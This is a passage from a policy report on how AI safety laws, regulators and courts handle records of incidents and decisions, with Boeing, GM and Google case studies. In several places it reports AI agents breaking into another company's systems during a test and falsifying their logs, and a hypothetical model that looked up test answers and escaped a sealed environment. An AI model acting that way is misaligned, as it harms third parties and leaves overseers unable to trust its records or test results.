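The public can't request incident reports or internal-use summaries, because the law exempts both from California's public records act. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises information on the incidents it has reviewed, so a reader might learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

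SB 53 comes closest to regulating internal investigations in its rules on employees. A large developer must give its risk staff a way to anonymously report serious dangers or breaches of the law. According to Kodama and Chen, the developer must also update the person who made the report each month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. This implies that the company will investigate, but the law doesn't specify what the company must write down when it finishes. The updates will probably leave some written record, since it is hard to brief an anonymous person face to face.

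### New York: the test records that disappeared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally contained a much stronger duty to create records. A 2025 draft published by the New York State Senate would have required large developers to record the specific tests they used to assess a model, and the results, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. PYMNTS described a similar duty in its account of the act before the final amendments.

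Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, this version brought the act closer to California's law. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article and removed the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments and results, as in California, but don't have to keep the evidence an outsider would need to check them.

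This was a real loss. Calder's model, for example, may have looked up some of its test answers on the internet. With good test records, someone else could repeat the tests on a system properly cut off from the internet and see whether the scores fell. Records of some tests, such as those on biological weapons, could be dangerous if the wrong people got them, but that is a reason to restrict access to them. Even the original duty covered only tests, so Calder still wouldn't have had to record the safety lead's objection to the release.

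New York's final act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has two tiers of duties, with the heavier tier for large developers (Davis Polk, 2026). These duties add to any that a company has under other laws (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026). The definition of a critical safety incident and the four items required in a report match California's, but the deadline is much shorter. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

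The "reasonable belief" test prevents a company from gaining time by never reaching a formal conclusion, but the act doesn't specify whose belief counts. In a case like OpenAI's missed warning of May 2026, a regulator would want to know what the team that saw the warning understood and whom it told, but the act doesn't require anyone to write that down.

New York could fill part of the gap without a new law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules under it. The New York State Senate's bill allows the office to consider further reporting requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". The office could use this power to require a follow-up report on causes and corrections, but it doesn't have to.

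Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, as in California. The office's first annual summary is due in January 2028. The final act omits the section on employees from the 2025 draft and has no equivalent of California's monthly updates on an investigation.

### Illinois: an outside auditor

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Its incident-reporting requirements resemble New York's, including the 72-hour deadline.

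Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether a large developer has published a framework, followed it and met the law's other transparency rules. The auditor must write a report, signed by the lead auditor, that describes any material deviation and the reason for it. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given the responsible senior staff enough power.

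The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

An audit could expose a missing decision record only if the company had promised to make one. Suppose Calder promised in its framework to document its reasons for every release. An auditor should then ask to see the documents, and would have to report a material failure to produce them. If Calder had made no such promise, it could release a model without writing down its reasons and still pass the audit.

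Illinois law also lets the developer limit the auditor's note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents at the developer's premises. These limits protect trade secrets, but if they are strict, the auditor could have to write part of the report from memory. Financial auditors, by contrast, must keep records that let an experienced outsider follow what they did and why.

New York may eventually add a similar requirement. Another bill published by the New York State Senate would require an outside verifier to check each year whether large developers had followed their frameworks and whether their redactions were allowed. The check on redactions would make it harder for developers to hide embarrassing findings.

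### The European Union: causes and reasons

The EU AI Act applies at a lower threshold than the US laws. It covers companies that have used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, grants a waiver. These companies must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.

A voluntary code of practice gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that have signed its Safety and Security chapter. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must show in another way that they comply with the act. In January 2026, Kodama and Chen expected the Commission to begin enforcement that August.

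A signatory must report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. It has 10 days to report a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

A signatory's reports to the EU's AI Office must include the root cause, the chain of events, and the corrective measures that the company took or recommended. The company must keep the documentation for at least five years. It could still brief its board orally, but it would also have to give the AI Office a written explanation of what went wrong. It can't easily avoid this by leaving the investigation open, because it would have to keep sending interim reports.

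The code also requires a signatory to give the AI Office a written safety review, called a Model Report, when it puts a model on the EU market, though part of the report can follow slightly later in some cases. In a section called "Reasons for proceeding", the company must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. It must also describe how it made the decision, including whether outsiders' views played a part. OpenAI's promise to explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable closely matches this requirement.

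This is the closest AI law comes to requiring companies to record their decisions. If Calder had signed the code and wanted to sell its model in Europe, it would have had to explain why it thought the test results were still reliable. However, the code doesn't expressly require the explanation to include objections that the company overruled. Signatories commit to letting staff challenge decisions about risk, so the company should hear an objection, but the objection may not appear in the report.

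Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions about assessing and reducing risk, so that they can show the AI Office that they followed the code. They don't have to keep this information in one place, and can compile it when the AI Office asks. This reduces paperwork, but an explanation compiled a year later may make the decision look more orderly than it was. Signatories must keep the more detailed documentation of each model, including its evaluations, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

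Companies write most of these documents for the regulator. The code requires a company to publish a summary of its Model Report only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the company can remove sensitive material. The company does not have to publish its incident reports.

### Two proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would create national rules on frameworks, audits and incident reports. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. It grew out of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

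HB9925 is not law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Later that month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. Any loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights would count, even if nobody got hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report the date, the reason the event qualified and whether it involved internal use. The Department of Commerce could require more information by regulation.

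Large developers would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, with the same retention period and the same freedom to restrict the auditor's notes. The redaction rule would be stricter than those in the states. A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the full text to the Commerce Department, which could then check whether the redaction was justified.

Each of the largest companies would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess how well it managed catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it used only in-house. This requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would report at least every six months, listing weaknesses and recommended corrections. It would also have to describe any important limits on its access, which would discourage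 companies from withholding files.

The company would have 14 days to describe in writing what it had done, or planned to do, about the recommendations. The verifier would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. Both would have to keep the full report and its supporting material for at least five years. These requirements resemble the rule that makes chemical plants document their response to every finding, and they are probably the best part of the bill. But the findings would be the verifier's, and the company could still do its own investigation by word of mouth.

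The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, such as incident reporting and outside audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the main targets. If the bill passed, New York might lose its chance to require follow-up reports after an incident.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a separate proposal from June, would require much more information about each incident. A developer would have seven days to send the Commerce Department a detailed description, including what it knew about the causes, such as a failed safeguard, and the likely effects on public safety. The developer would then have to send further reports as it learned more.

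The list of reportable events covers models that try to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems. It also includes near misses in which only luck prevented a serious danger. The near-miss provision resembles the chemical industry's rule, and none of the three state laws has an equivalent.

In return, the bill would give developers legal protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or obtain it through discovery. Agencies couldn't use the information to regulate or punish the developer, except for breaking the reporting rule. Filing a report wouldn't waive privilege, so a company wouldn't lose protection the way a law firm did in *SEC v. Herrera*, when it described its interview notes to a regulator.

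The protection would also cover communications and material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. An engineer's analysis of how to fix a server has another purpose, so an opponent in court could still try to obtain it. A cautious company might therefore write as little as possible for its own engineers, even if it writes a good report for the government.

The table compares the main duties in each law and bill.

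| | Write | Keep | Hand over | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Framework, risk summaries, short incident reports | Redacted information for five years | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Framework and transparency reports |
| **New York, from 2027** | As California | As California | As California | As California |
| **Illinois, from 2027–28** | As California, plus the auditor's report | Also the audit report, while a model is in use plus five years | Also the redacted audit report | Also the redacted audit report and a summary |
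| **EU code** | Framework, Model Report with reasons, incident reports with causes | Incident documents for five years, model documentation for ten | All of these to the AI Office | Summaries, where necessary |
| **FRONTIER Act (proposed)** | As Illinois, plus verifiers' reports and the company's responses | Also verifiers' reports and supporting material for five years | Also full versions of redacted documents | Also redacted verifiers' reports |
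| **AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed)** | Detailed incident reports and updates | No set period | Reports to the Commerce Department | Nothing |

### When a company's own promises become binding

California's law can turn a company's promise to keep records into a legal duty. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen point out. New York's act has a similar rule, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

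OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes a promise to document safety decisions. If that promise is part of the framework OpenAI publishes under SB 53, California could penalise the company for failing to document a release decision. But OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a court might first have to decide which promises are binding.

Anthropic's promises to write Risk Reports and to document investigations of reported breaches could become binding in the same way. But the promise about investigations covers only breaches of its scaling policy, so the company wouldn't necessarily document other investigations.

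The law can only enforce a promise as the company wrote it, so OpenAI's optional retrospectives after incidents would stay optional. The penalties may even encourage vague promises, because it is easier to catch a company breaking a precise one. A company can also weaken a promise at any time, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Once OpenAI finishes rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, readers will be able to check whether the new version still includes the promise to document decisions.

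OpenAI made other commitments to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in a memorandum signed in October 2025, when the company was restructuring. The memorandum gives the chair of OpenAI's safety committee the right to observe every meeting of the for-profit company's board, and access to the information that board receives about AI safety decisions. This should make it harder to withhold safety information from the committee, but the right of access doesn't require anyone to put that information in writing.

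### Two investigations under these laws

If a company's board hires lawyers to find out whether its executives have been candid, as OpenAI's board did after Altman's dismissal, none of these laws or bills would require a written report instead of an oral one. They impose duties when a company releases a model, assesses a risk or suffers an incident, and a chief executive can mislead the board without any of these happening.

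Some of the rules could still lead to a document related to the problem. If a member of the risk staff in California had reported the executives for hiding a catastrophic danger, the company would have to give that person monthly updates. An Illinois auditor might find that senior safety staff had too little power to do their jobs. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so investigators might look into what an executive had told the public. But the board could end its own inquiry with an oral briefing without breaking any of these rules.

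When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the state laws may not apply. The best argument that they do is that the agents falsified their logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. A regulator would also have to show that this deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even if the incident qualified, state law wouldn't have required anything like the 37 pages OpenAI published, since California's four-item report might fit on one page.

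Under the EU's code, the break-in would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory would have to report it within five days and later explain the root cause and how it corrected the problem. The FRONTIER Act would require a short report because the developer had lost control of a model. The Commerce Department could also order an outside assessment if the developer was one of the largest companies. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a detailed report and updates because its list of incidents includes gaining unauthorised access.

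Calder's incident, which apparently harmed nobody, is less serious and harder to classify. The state laws almost certainly wouldn't cover it, and the EU's code probably wouldn't either. The AI Incident Reporting Act might, because the model got around the sealed environment in a test that wasn't designed to provoke such behaviour. But the seven days would begin only when Calder knew, or reasonably believed, that this had happened, and Calder arguably didn't believe it yet when the safety lead typed "configuration error".

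All of the incident rules depend on the company first judging whether an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The company must give its reasons if it decides that the event qualifies, but none of the rules expressly requires reasons if it decides otherwise. In that case the regulator receives no report, and may never learn that anyone considered sending one.

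## What can a regulator find out when nothing was written?

A regulator can often work out what happened without a written account, using machine logs and people's messages. It is much harder to find out who made a decision, what they knew and why they made it. After a panel blew out of a Boeing aircraft in 2024, investigators spent more than 17 months on the case and never learned who had opened the panel at the factory.

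### From a document demand to sworn testimony

Suppose a US regulator starts investigating Calder, the invented AI developer, a year after its model reached the internet during tests. The regulator tells Calder to preserve anything relevant, then demands documents. Calder hands over its incident policy, the ticket marked "configuration error" and the board minutes, which contain a single line about the lawyers' briefing. Calder deleted the network logs long ago, so they survive only if an engineer saved a copy. If the regulator asks for every report on the cause of the incident, Calder can truthfully reply that it has none.

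Next, the regulator chooses whose files to search, usually negotiating the names, dates and search terms with the company's lawyers. The search will probably turn up the engineers' chat thread about the server and the calendar entry for the meeting where the chief executive approved the release. But it covers only the people on the list, and if an engineer raised a doubt aloud and never typed it, the regulator has no reason to add another name.

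Interviews can fill some of the gaps. The head of research can say who was at the meeting, and the safety lead can describe the objection. But by then both know how the release turned out, and each has a reason to remember the conversation as sensible. An investigator would normally check a witness's memory against an email or a note. At Calder, the investigator could only compare three people's memories of a forty-minute meeting with one another.

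A regulator can often order someone to testify under oath if that person refuses an interview or gives answers the regulator doubts. Lying then becomes a crime, and the transcript may be the first written record of what people said at the meeting. But witnesses who don't remember can say so, and a false claim of forgetting is hard to disprove without a document. Witnesses can also refuse to incriminate themselves, and the company can stop them from revealing its lawyers' advice.

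### Demanding answers instead of documents

Some regulators can require a company to answer written questions as well as hand over existing documents, which forces it to create a record after the event. Calder would have to find out from its staff who attended the release meeting and what objections they raised, and then put the answers in writing.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has both powers. Its civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, can require documents, written answers and testimony. It can also order companies to write special reports, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies that offer AI chatbots, asking, among other things, how they reduced harm to children and enforced their own rules.

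Written answers have their own weaknesses. Lawyers draft them, usually to admit as little as possible, and the company may not know the answer. They also reflect how people explain a decision after an investigation has begun. Still, a regulator that can demand only documents has to stop when Calder replies that there are none, while one that can ask questions may at least learn whom to interview.

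### The Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 about six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the side of the aircraft where some airlines have an exit. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

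Boeing's procedures required a "removal record" whenever workers disturbed a part that had already passed inspection. The record would have listed the steps for refitting the bolts and required an inspector to check them. Nobody created one, so nobody inspected the plug after workers closed it, which helped to cause the accident. The missing record also hindered the investigation, because nobody could look up who had opened the plug.

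The NTSB had to reconstruct events from records that people had made for other reasons. On 1 September 2023, Boeing workers noticed five faulty rivets next to the plug. Boeing had to open the plug before a supplier's mechanics could replace them. Staff discussed the delay for more than two weeks in a tool for tracking production problems. On 17 September, one of them warned there that someone would have to write a removal record before the plug was opened. At 7 a.m. the next day, a staff member wrote that, according to the door manager, the "door is being opened by mechanic".

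Investigators compared these entries with emails, text messages, photographs, timecards and the log of people entering the fuselage. They established that the plug was open by late that morning and that somebody closed it on 19 September, between 5:09 p.m. and about 6:39 p.m. The later time comes from a photograph that Boeing employees texted to each other while discussing the cabin interior. It shows the closed plug, with bolts missing from all three visible positions.

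The investigators could narrow down when the plug was closed to a 90-minute period, but they couldn't identify who closed it. They collected statements from 24 members of the door team and many others, and interviewed 17 people from the production line. None of them said they knew who had opened or closed the plug, or why there was no record. The door manager had no independent memory of asking anyone to open it. The team's most experienced member, who normally did this job, was on leave on both days. Boeing kept security video for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the plug was closed.

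In March 2024 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had failed to provide important documents and access to staff, as AviationPros' *Sen. Cantwell to Boeing* (2024) reported. Boeing replied that if nobody had documented the removal, there would be no documents to share. Boeing was probably right, but a regulator given this answer has to work out whether the record never existed, was lost or is being hidden. The NTSB needed a search of Boeing's manufacturing system and many interviews to be confident that no record had ever existed.

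Without a record, a guess can also easily become the official account. In June 2024 Boeing's head of quality told journalists that the company knew the crew that prepares aircraft to leave the factory had closed the plug. At a hearing that August, after going through the timeline with investigators, the same executive agreed that the interviews had not identified who closed it.

In conclusions published on 24 June 2025, the NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal procedure consistently. It also blamed ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration. The instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long, and Boeing had substantially revised them 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing or the regulator raised 16 compliance problems involving those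 instructions.

Boeing had kept its audits, training courses and old versions of its instructions, so the NTSB could explain the most important thing, which was why such a mistake was likely. But it could not say whether the worker who opened the plug knew that a record was necessary, because it didn't know who the worker was. According to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*, investigators said that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident.

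No one can be sure how often this had happened before, either. Boeing searched its records and found 62 earlier instances in which workers had opened or removed a plug during production and documented it properly, but that count can't include any that nobody wrote down.

Automatic records don't help if nobody saves them. The aircraft's cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and it had recorded over the accident flight before anyone preserved it. The NTSB listed more than 20 investigations since 2018 that had been hampered by overwritten recordings. Calder's 30-day limit on its logs creates the same risk, and an AI company may take longer than an airline to realise that something has gone wrong.

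### General Motors: meetings without notes

At Boeing, one required form was missing. At General Motors (GM), people had held safety meetings for years without keeping proper notes.

In 2014 GM recalled about 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. When it did, the engine stalled and the airbags would not work in a crash. At the time, GM linked more than a dozen deaths to the fault, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. An engineer had approved the switch in 2002 even though it fell far below GM's specifications.

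GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long, and he did more in three months than most regulators could. He told the Senate that he began in March 2014 (Valukas 2014, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*), and GM released his report of more than 300 pages in June. His team held over 350 interviews with more than 230 people and reviewed 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

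Even so, the team could not establish some basic facts. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes the report's finding that some employees took no notes in important safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers "did not want such notes taken". For many meetings, Valukas found no clear record of who attended, what they discussed or what they decided. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) reported that the switch had passed through an "astonishing number of committees", but that the identity of any actual decision-maker was "impenetrable".

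GM's lawyers may never have told employees to stop taking notes, though some employees believed they had. Investigators found no evidence of such an order, according to *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014), and Valukas called the belief an urban myth. But GM had trained some staff in 2008 on words to avoid in writing, which must have made the myth easier to believe. A regulator searching for a policy against taking notes would have found none. The OpenAI employees who stayed out of a Slack channel about their chief executive's investment apparently acted on a similar belief.

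GM did have a written record of one decision, its change to the design of the switch. It had quietly made the change without giving the switch a new part number, so engineers couldn't understand why newer cars had fewer problems. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reported that the engineer responsible for the switch testified that he did not remember authorising the change. A form with his signature showed that he had. The change itself came to light because an expert working for a victim's family compared old and new switches.

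The lack of notes also hurt GM's leaders. Valukas concluded that top executives, including the chief executive, Mary Barra, had not known about the switch problem until December 2013. One victim's mother publicly doubted this. Valukas may well have been right, but good minutes from the earlier meetings would have given her a much better reason to believe him.

The car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), used its power to demand answers when it sent GM 107 questions that March in its *Special Order* (2014). GM missed the deadline for many of them while it waited for Valukas to finish his investigation. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) required GM to pay $7,000 for each day of delay until it gave the regulator a written factual report on that investigation. So a regulator can make a company turn its internal investigation into a written account, although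 this fine was tiny for GM, at about $420,000 for two months. A separate $35 million penalty, the maximum, was for reporting the defect late.

Although GM had published the report, a federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that it could withhold the notes and memos of Valukas's interviews from people suing the company, because the interviews were meant to help GM get legal advice, according to Courthouse News. A company that worries about having to hand over its lawyers' notes can therefore still write a full report, though *SEC v. Herrera* showed that the risk is greater if the lawyers describe particular interviews to a regulator.

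### Messages that disappear or move to private phones

Messages on private apps are written, but a regulator may never see them. US financial regulators have done the most to punish companies that let this happen.

The campaign accelerated in December 2021, when JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million because employees, including senior managers, had discussed business on WhatsApp, text messages and personal email. The SEC found that the bank had often failed to search personal phones when it answered subpoenas in other cases, so investigators had unknowingly been drawing conclusions from incomplete files.

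By early 2025 the SEC had imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on over 100 firms for such failures. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, had added more than $1 billion. Many firms also had to hire consultants to review how they kept messages.

The regular rounds of penalties appear to have ended soon afterwards. In January 2025 the SEC announced settlements with 12 firms, worth about $63 million in total. A week later its leadership changed, and two commissioners who had criticised the campaign became a majority. In April 2025 the securities industry's own regulator, FINRA, asked for comments on whether record-keeping rules should change to suit modern ways of working. But the basic duty to keep business messages remains, so a firm that relaxes its controls now could be penalised if future regulators are less lenient.

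Employees can still get around the US rules by making a phone call. The European Union goes further and requires investment firms to record calls about clients' orders and write down the relevant details of face-to-face conversations about those orders.

AI companies have no general duty to keep every business message, but once an investigation begins, they must preserve what is relevant. In January 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division revised their standard preservation letters and document demands to specify that this includes messages on workplace chat tools such as Slack and on apps such as Signal that can delete messages automatically. The agencies also warned that failing to keep such messages could lead to prosecution for obstruction of justice.

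The guidance only clarified an existing duty. If Calder's managers used Signal, they would have to turn off automatic deletion once they received the FTC's letter or had good reason to expect an investigation. Messages innocently deleted before then would still be lost, and the guidance would not stop the managers from meeting in person instead.

### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC is now using these powers on AI companies. On 30 September 2026, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible safety risks from their products (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Walker reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

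On 14 October the FTC sent the two companies demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), citing a person familiar with the inquiry, reported in *Scoop* that the demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and details of privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. By mid-October the inquiry had reached the first of the steps described above. The later steps could take a long time, because a company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, and the FTC needs a court order to enforce one.

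Curi said the focus was possible breaches of consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC therefore has a reason to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew. For the Hugging Face incident, it can start with OpenAI's long technical report and the messages of the people who saw odd behaviour in May. The outside organisations could matter just as much, because if they include evaluators such as METR, the FTC may get copies of evidence from someone other than the company under investigation.

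The planned testimony is the FTC's best chance of learning about decisions that nobody recorded. Under its rules, the FTC can also order a company to choose someone to testify on its behalf, and that witness must give any information known or reasonably available to the company. A witness for OpenAI couldn't just claim not to know what engineers told their managers in May, because someone would have to ask the engineers before the testimony.

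### The EU's AI Office

Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand the documentation that the act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. The second power matters more when nothing was written, because a company can't satisfy a request for information just by replying that no document exists.

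The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. This could show whether Calder's model still looks for ways out of a sealed environment, but it wouldn't reveal why Calder decided to release the model. Before making a formal demand, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

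A company that ignores a request, or gives a false or incomplete answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a far stronger threat than GM's fine of $7,000 a day. But the act's powers over general-purpose models don't let the AI Office make an executive testify under oath, so it mostly has to rely on answers prepared by the company and its lawyers.

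In competition cases, EU courts have held that a company must answer factual questions but doesn't have to admit that it broke the law. If the same limit applies here, the AI Office could ask who attended a meeting and what test results they had, but not whether they knew that the release was illegal.

### Which powers could reach an oral finding?

What a regulator can find out depends mostly on who delivered the finding. Suppose either the engineers who investigated or the outside law firm told Calder's directors that the safety lead had dismissed the first warning without checking it.

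| Power | Engineers told the board | Lawyers told the board |
|---|---|---|
| **FTC: existing documents** | Chat messages and test results, but no findings | The same; any notes by the lawyers are probably protected |
| **FTC: written answers** | The findings, in the company's words | The underlying facts, but not the lawyers' conclusions |
| **FTC: testimony under oath** | The findings, as far as witnesses remember them | The underlying facts, as far as witnesses remember them |
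| **EU: requests for information** | The findings, if they bear on compliance with the act | The underlying facts; protection for the conclusions is less settled |
| **EU: tests of the model** | How the model behaves now | How the model behaves now |

The EU entry is uncertain because EU courts have protected less legal advice than American courts have. In competition investigations, they have protected communications with independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but not those with a company's in-house lawyers. It isn't clear whether the AI Office would follow that approach, or how it would treat advice from an American law firm.

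If the FTC had a reason to examine WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal, it could demand the original documents that the lawyers read and question the former directors about what Altman had told them. It could probably also find out when the oral briefings took place and who attended, because privilege doesn't usually cover those details. But if it asked Bret Taylor or Larry Summers what the lawyers had concluded, OpenAI could object. The FTC would then have to interview the witnesses again and reach its own conclusion, at least two and a half years after the first investigators finished.

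## How do courts treat a record that was never made?

US courts can severely punish a company for destroying a record, but they rarely punish it for never making one. A company with nothing in writing may still lose its case, because it has less evidence that it acted sensibly. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, judges have also let shareholders sue directors, partly because board minutes showed no discussion of safety.

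### When losing evidence breaks the rules

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal judge can do when a party to a lawsuit loses electronic evidence. Before the current version took effect in December 2015, some appeals courts let jurors assume that evidence a party had lost through carelessness would have hurt that party's case, while others required bad faith. Companies spent too much on keeping everything because they feared severe penalties, according to the drafters' note, which e-Discovery Team reprints.

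The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that a judge must now find three things before doing anything about missing evidence: that the party should have preserved it for a lawsuit, that the party failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that nobody can restore or replace it.

The duty to preserve comes from older case law and begins when a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable. Calder, the invented AI developer, can therefore let its network logs expire after thirty days as long as it has no good reason to expect a claim and no other law requires it to keep them. If another law did require this, deleting the logs wouldn't automatically break Rule 37(e), but the breach could help someone suing Calder, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*. If Calder knew about the law and usually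 obeyed it, a judge might infer that it had deleted these logs on purpose. If the law existed to protect people like the plaintiff, the judge might also decide that Calder should have foreseen the lawsuit.

The company's motives don't matter when a judge decides whether its steps were reasonable. The drafters didn't demand perfection, so a company that loses a server in a flood may be blameless. But they expected more of companies with experience of litigation.

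Rule 37(e) does not apply, even to deliberate deletion, if the same evidence turns up elsewhere, such as in another company's files. The judge may still be able to use other powers to punish the attempt to destroy evidence.

If the evidence is gone and its loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm. These can still be serious, such as treating certain facts as proved, stopping the company from contesting a claim, or letting jurors hear about the missing evidence.

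A judge can impose the harshest penalties only if the company intended to keep the evidence out of the lawsuit. The judge can then presume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the company (an "adverse inference"), tell jurors that they may or must presume this, or decide the case against the company.

None of these penalties could apply to Calder's forty-minute release meeting, because nobody took notes. A party seeking penalties must first show that the missing evidence once existed, according to Drew Eckl & Farnham's *Failure to take reasonable steps to preserve electronically stored information*. Rule 37(e) doesn't require anyone to create a record, so Calder didn't lose evidence by not taking notes.

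Rule 37(e) also wouldn't apply if the safety lead had written the objection on paper and later thrown it away, because the rule covers only electronic information. The older case law on physical evidence varies across the country, and in some places carelessness can be enough for an adverse inference.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google's chat system used to delete one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. In 2020 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store. Google told the relevant employees to preserve evidence, but left each of them to decide which chats to save.

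Judge James Donato, who heard the Epic case in California, ruled in March 2023 that Google had meant to keep the messages out of the lawsuit. Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* quotes the remedy that Donato later chose, "a permissive adverse inference instruction". It allowed but did not require jurors to assume that the lost messages would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic that December, but jurors don't give reasons, so nobody knows how much the instruction affected the verdict.

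Two other judges criticised Google but imposed no penalty. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He didn't punish Google for the lost chats because doing so wouldn't have changed his decision on liability, but he warned that it might not escape a penalty next time. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over its advertising technology. She said Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*, but she didn't need to decide whether to sanction it because the government had won on the available evidence.

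The judges responded differently mainly because Donato had to tell a jury what to make of a gap in the evidence, while Mehta and Brinkema sat without juries and could weigh the gap themselves. In May 2025, advertisers suing Google in New York also asked for an adverse inference, according to MLex's *Advertisers ask US judge to place adverse inference on Google* (2025).

Google had also trained its staff to "communicate with care", which meant avoiding words such as "market share" and "dominance", and copying in a lawyer when they wrote about sensitive subjects. Donato, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, wrote after the trial in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* that witnesses had revealed "even more troubling evidence" that employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed privilege. Mehta wrote of "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating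 a paper trail", and thought the training had been effective.

Under Rule 37(e), a court could penalize Google for the deleted chats but not for the emails its employees had been trained not to write. At most, that training could help prove why Google let the chats disappear. The OpenAI employees who avoided a Slack channel about their chief executive's investment destroyed nothing, so a court could not have imposed a penalty under this rule.

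### Using a record, or a gap in one, as evidence

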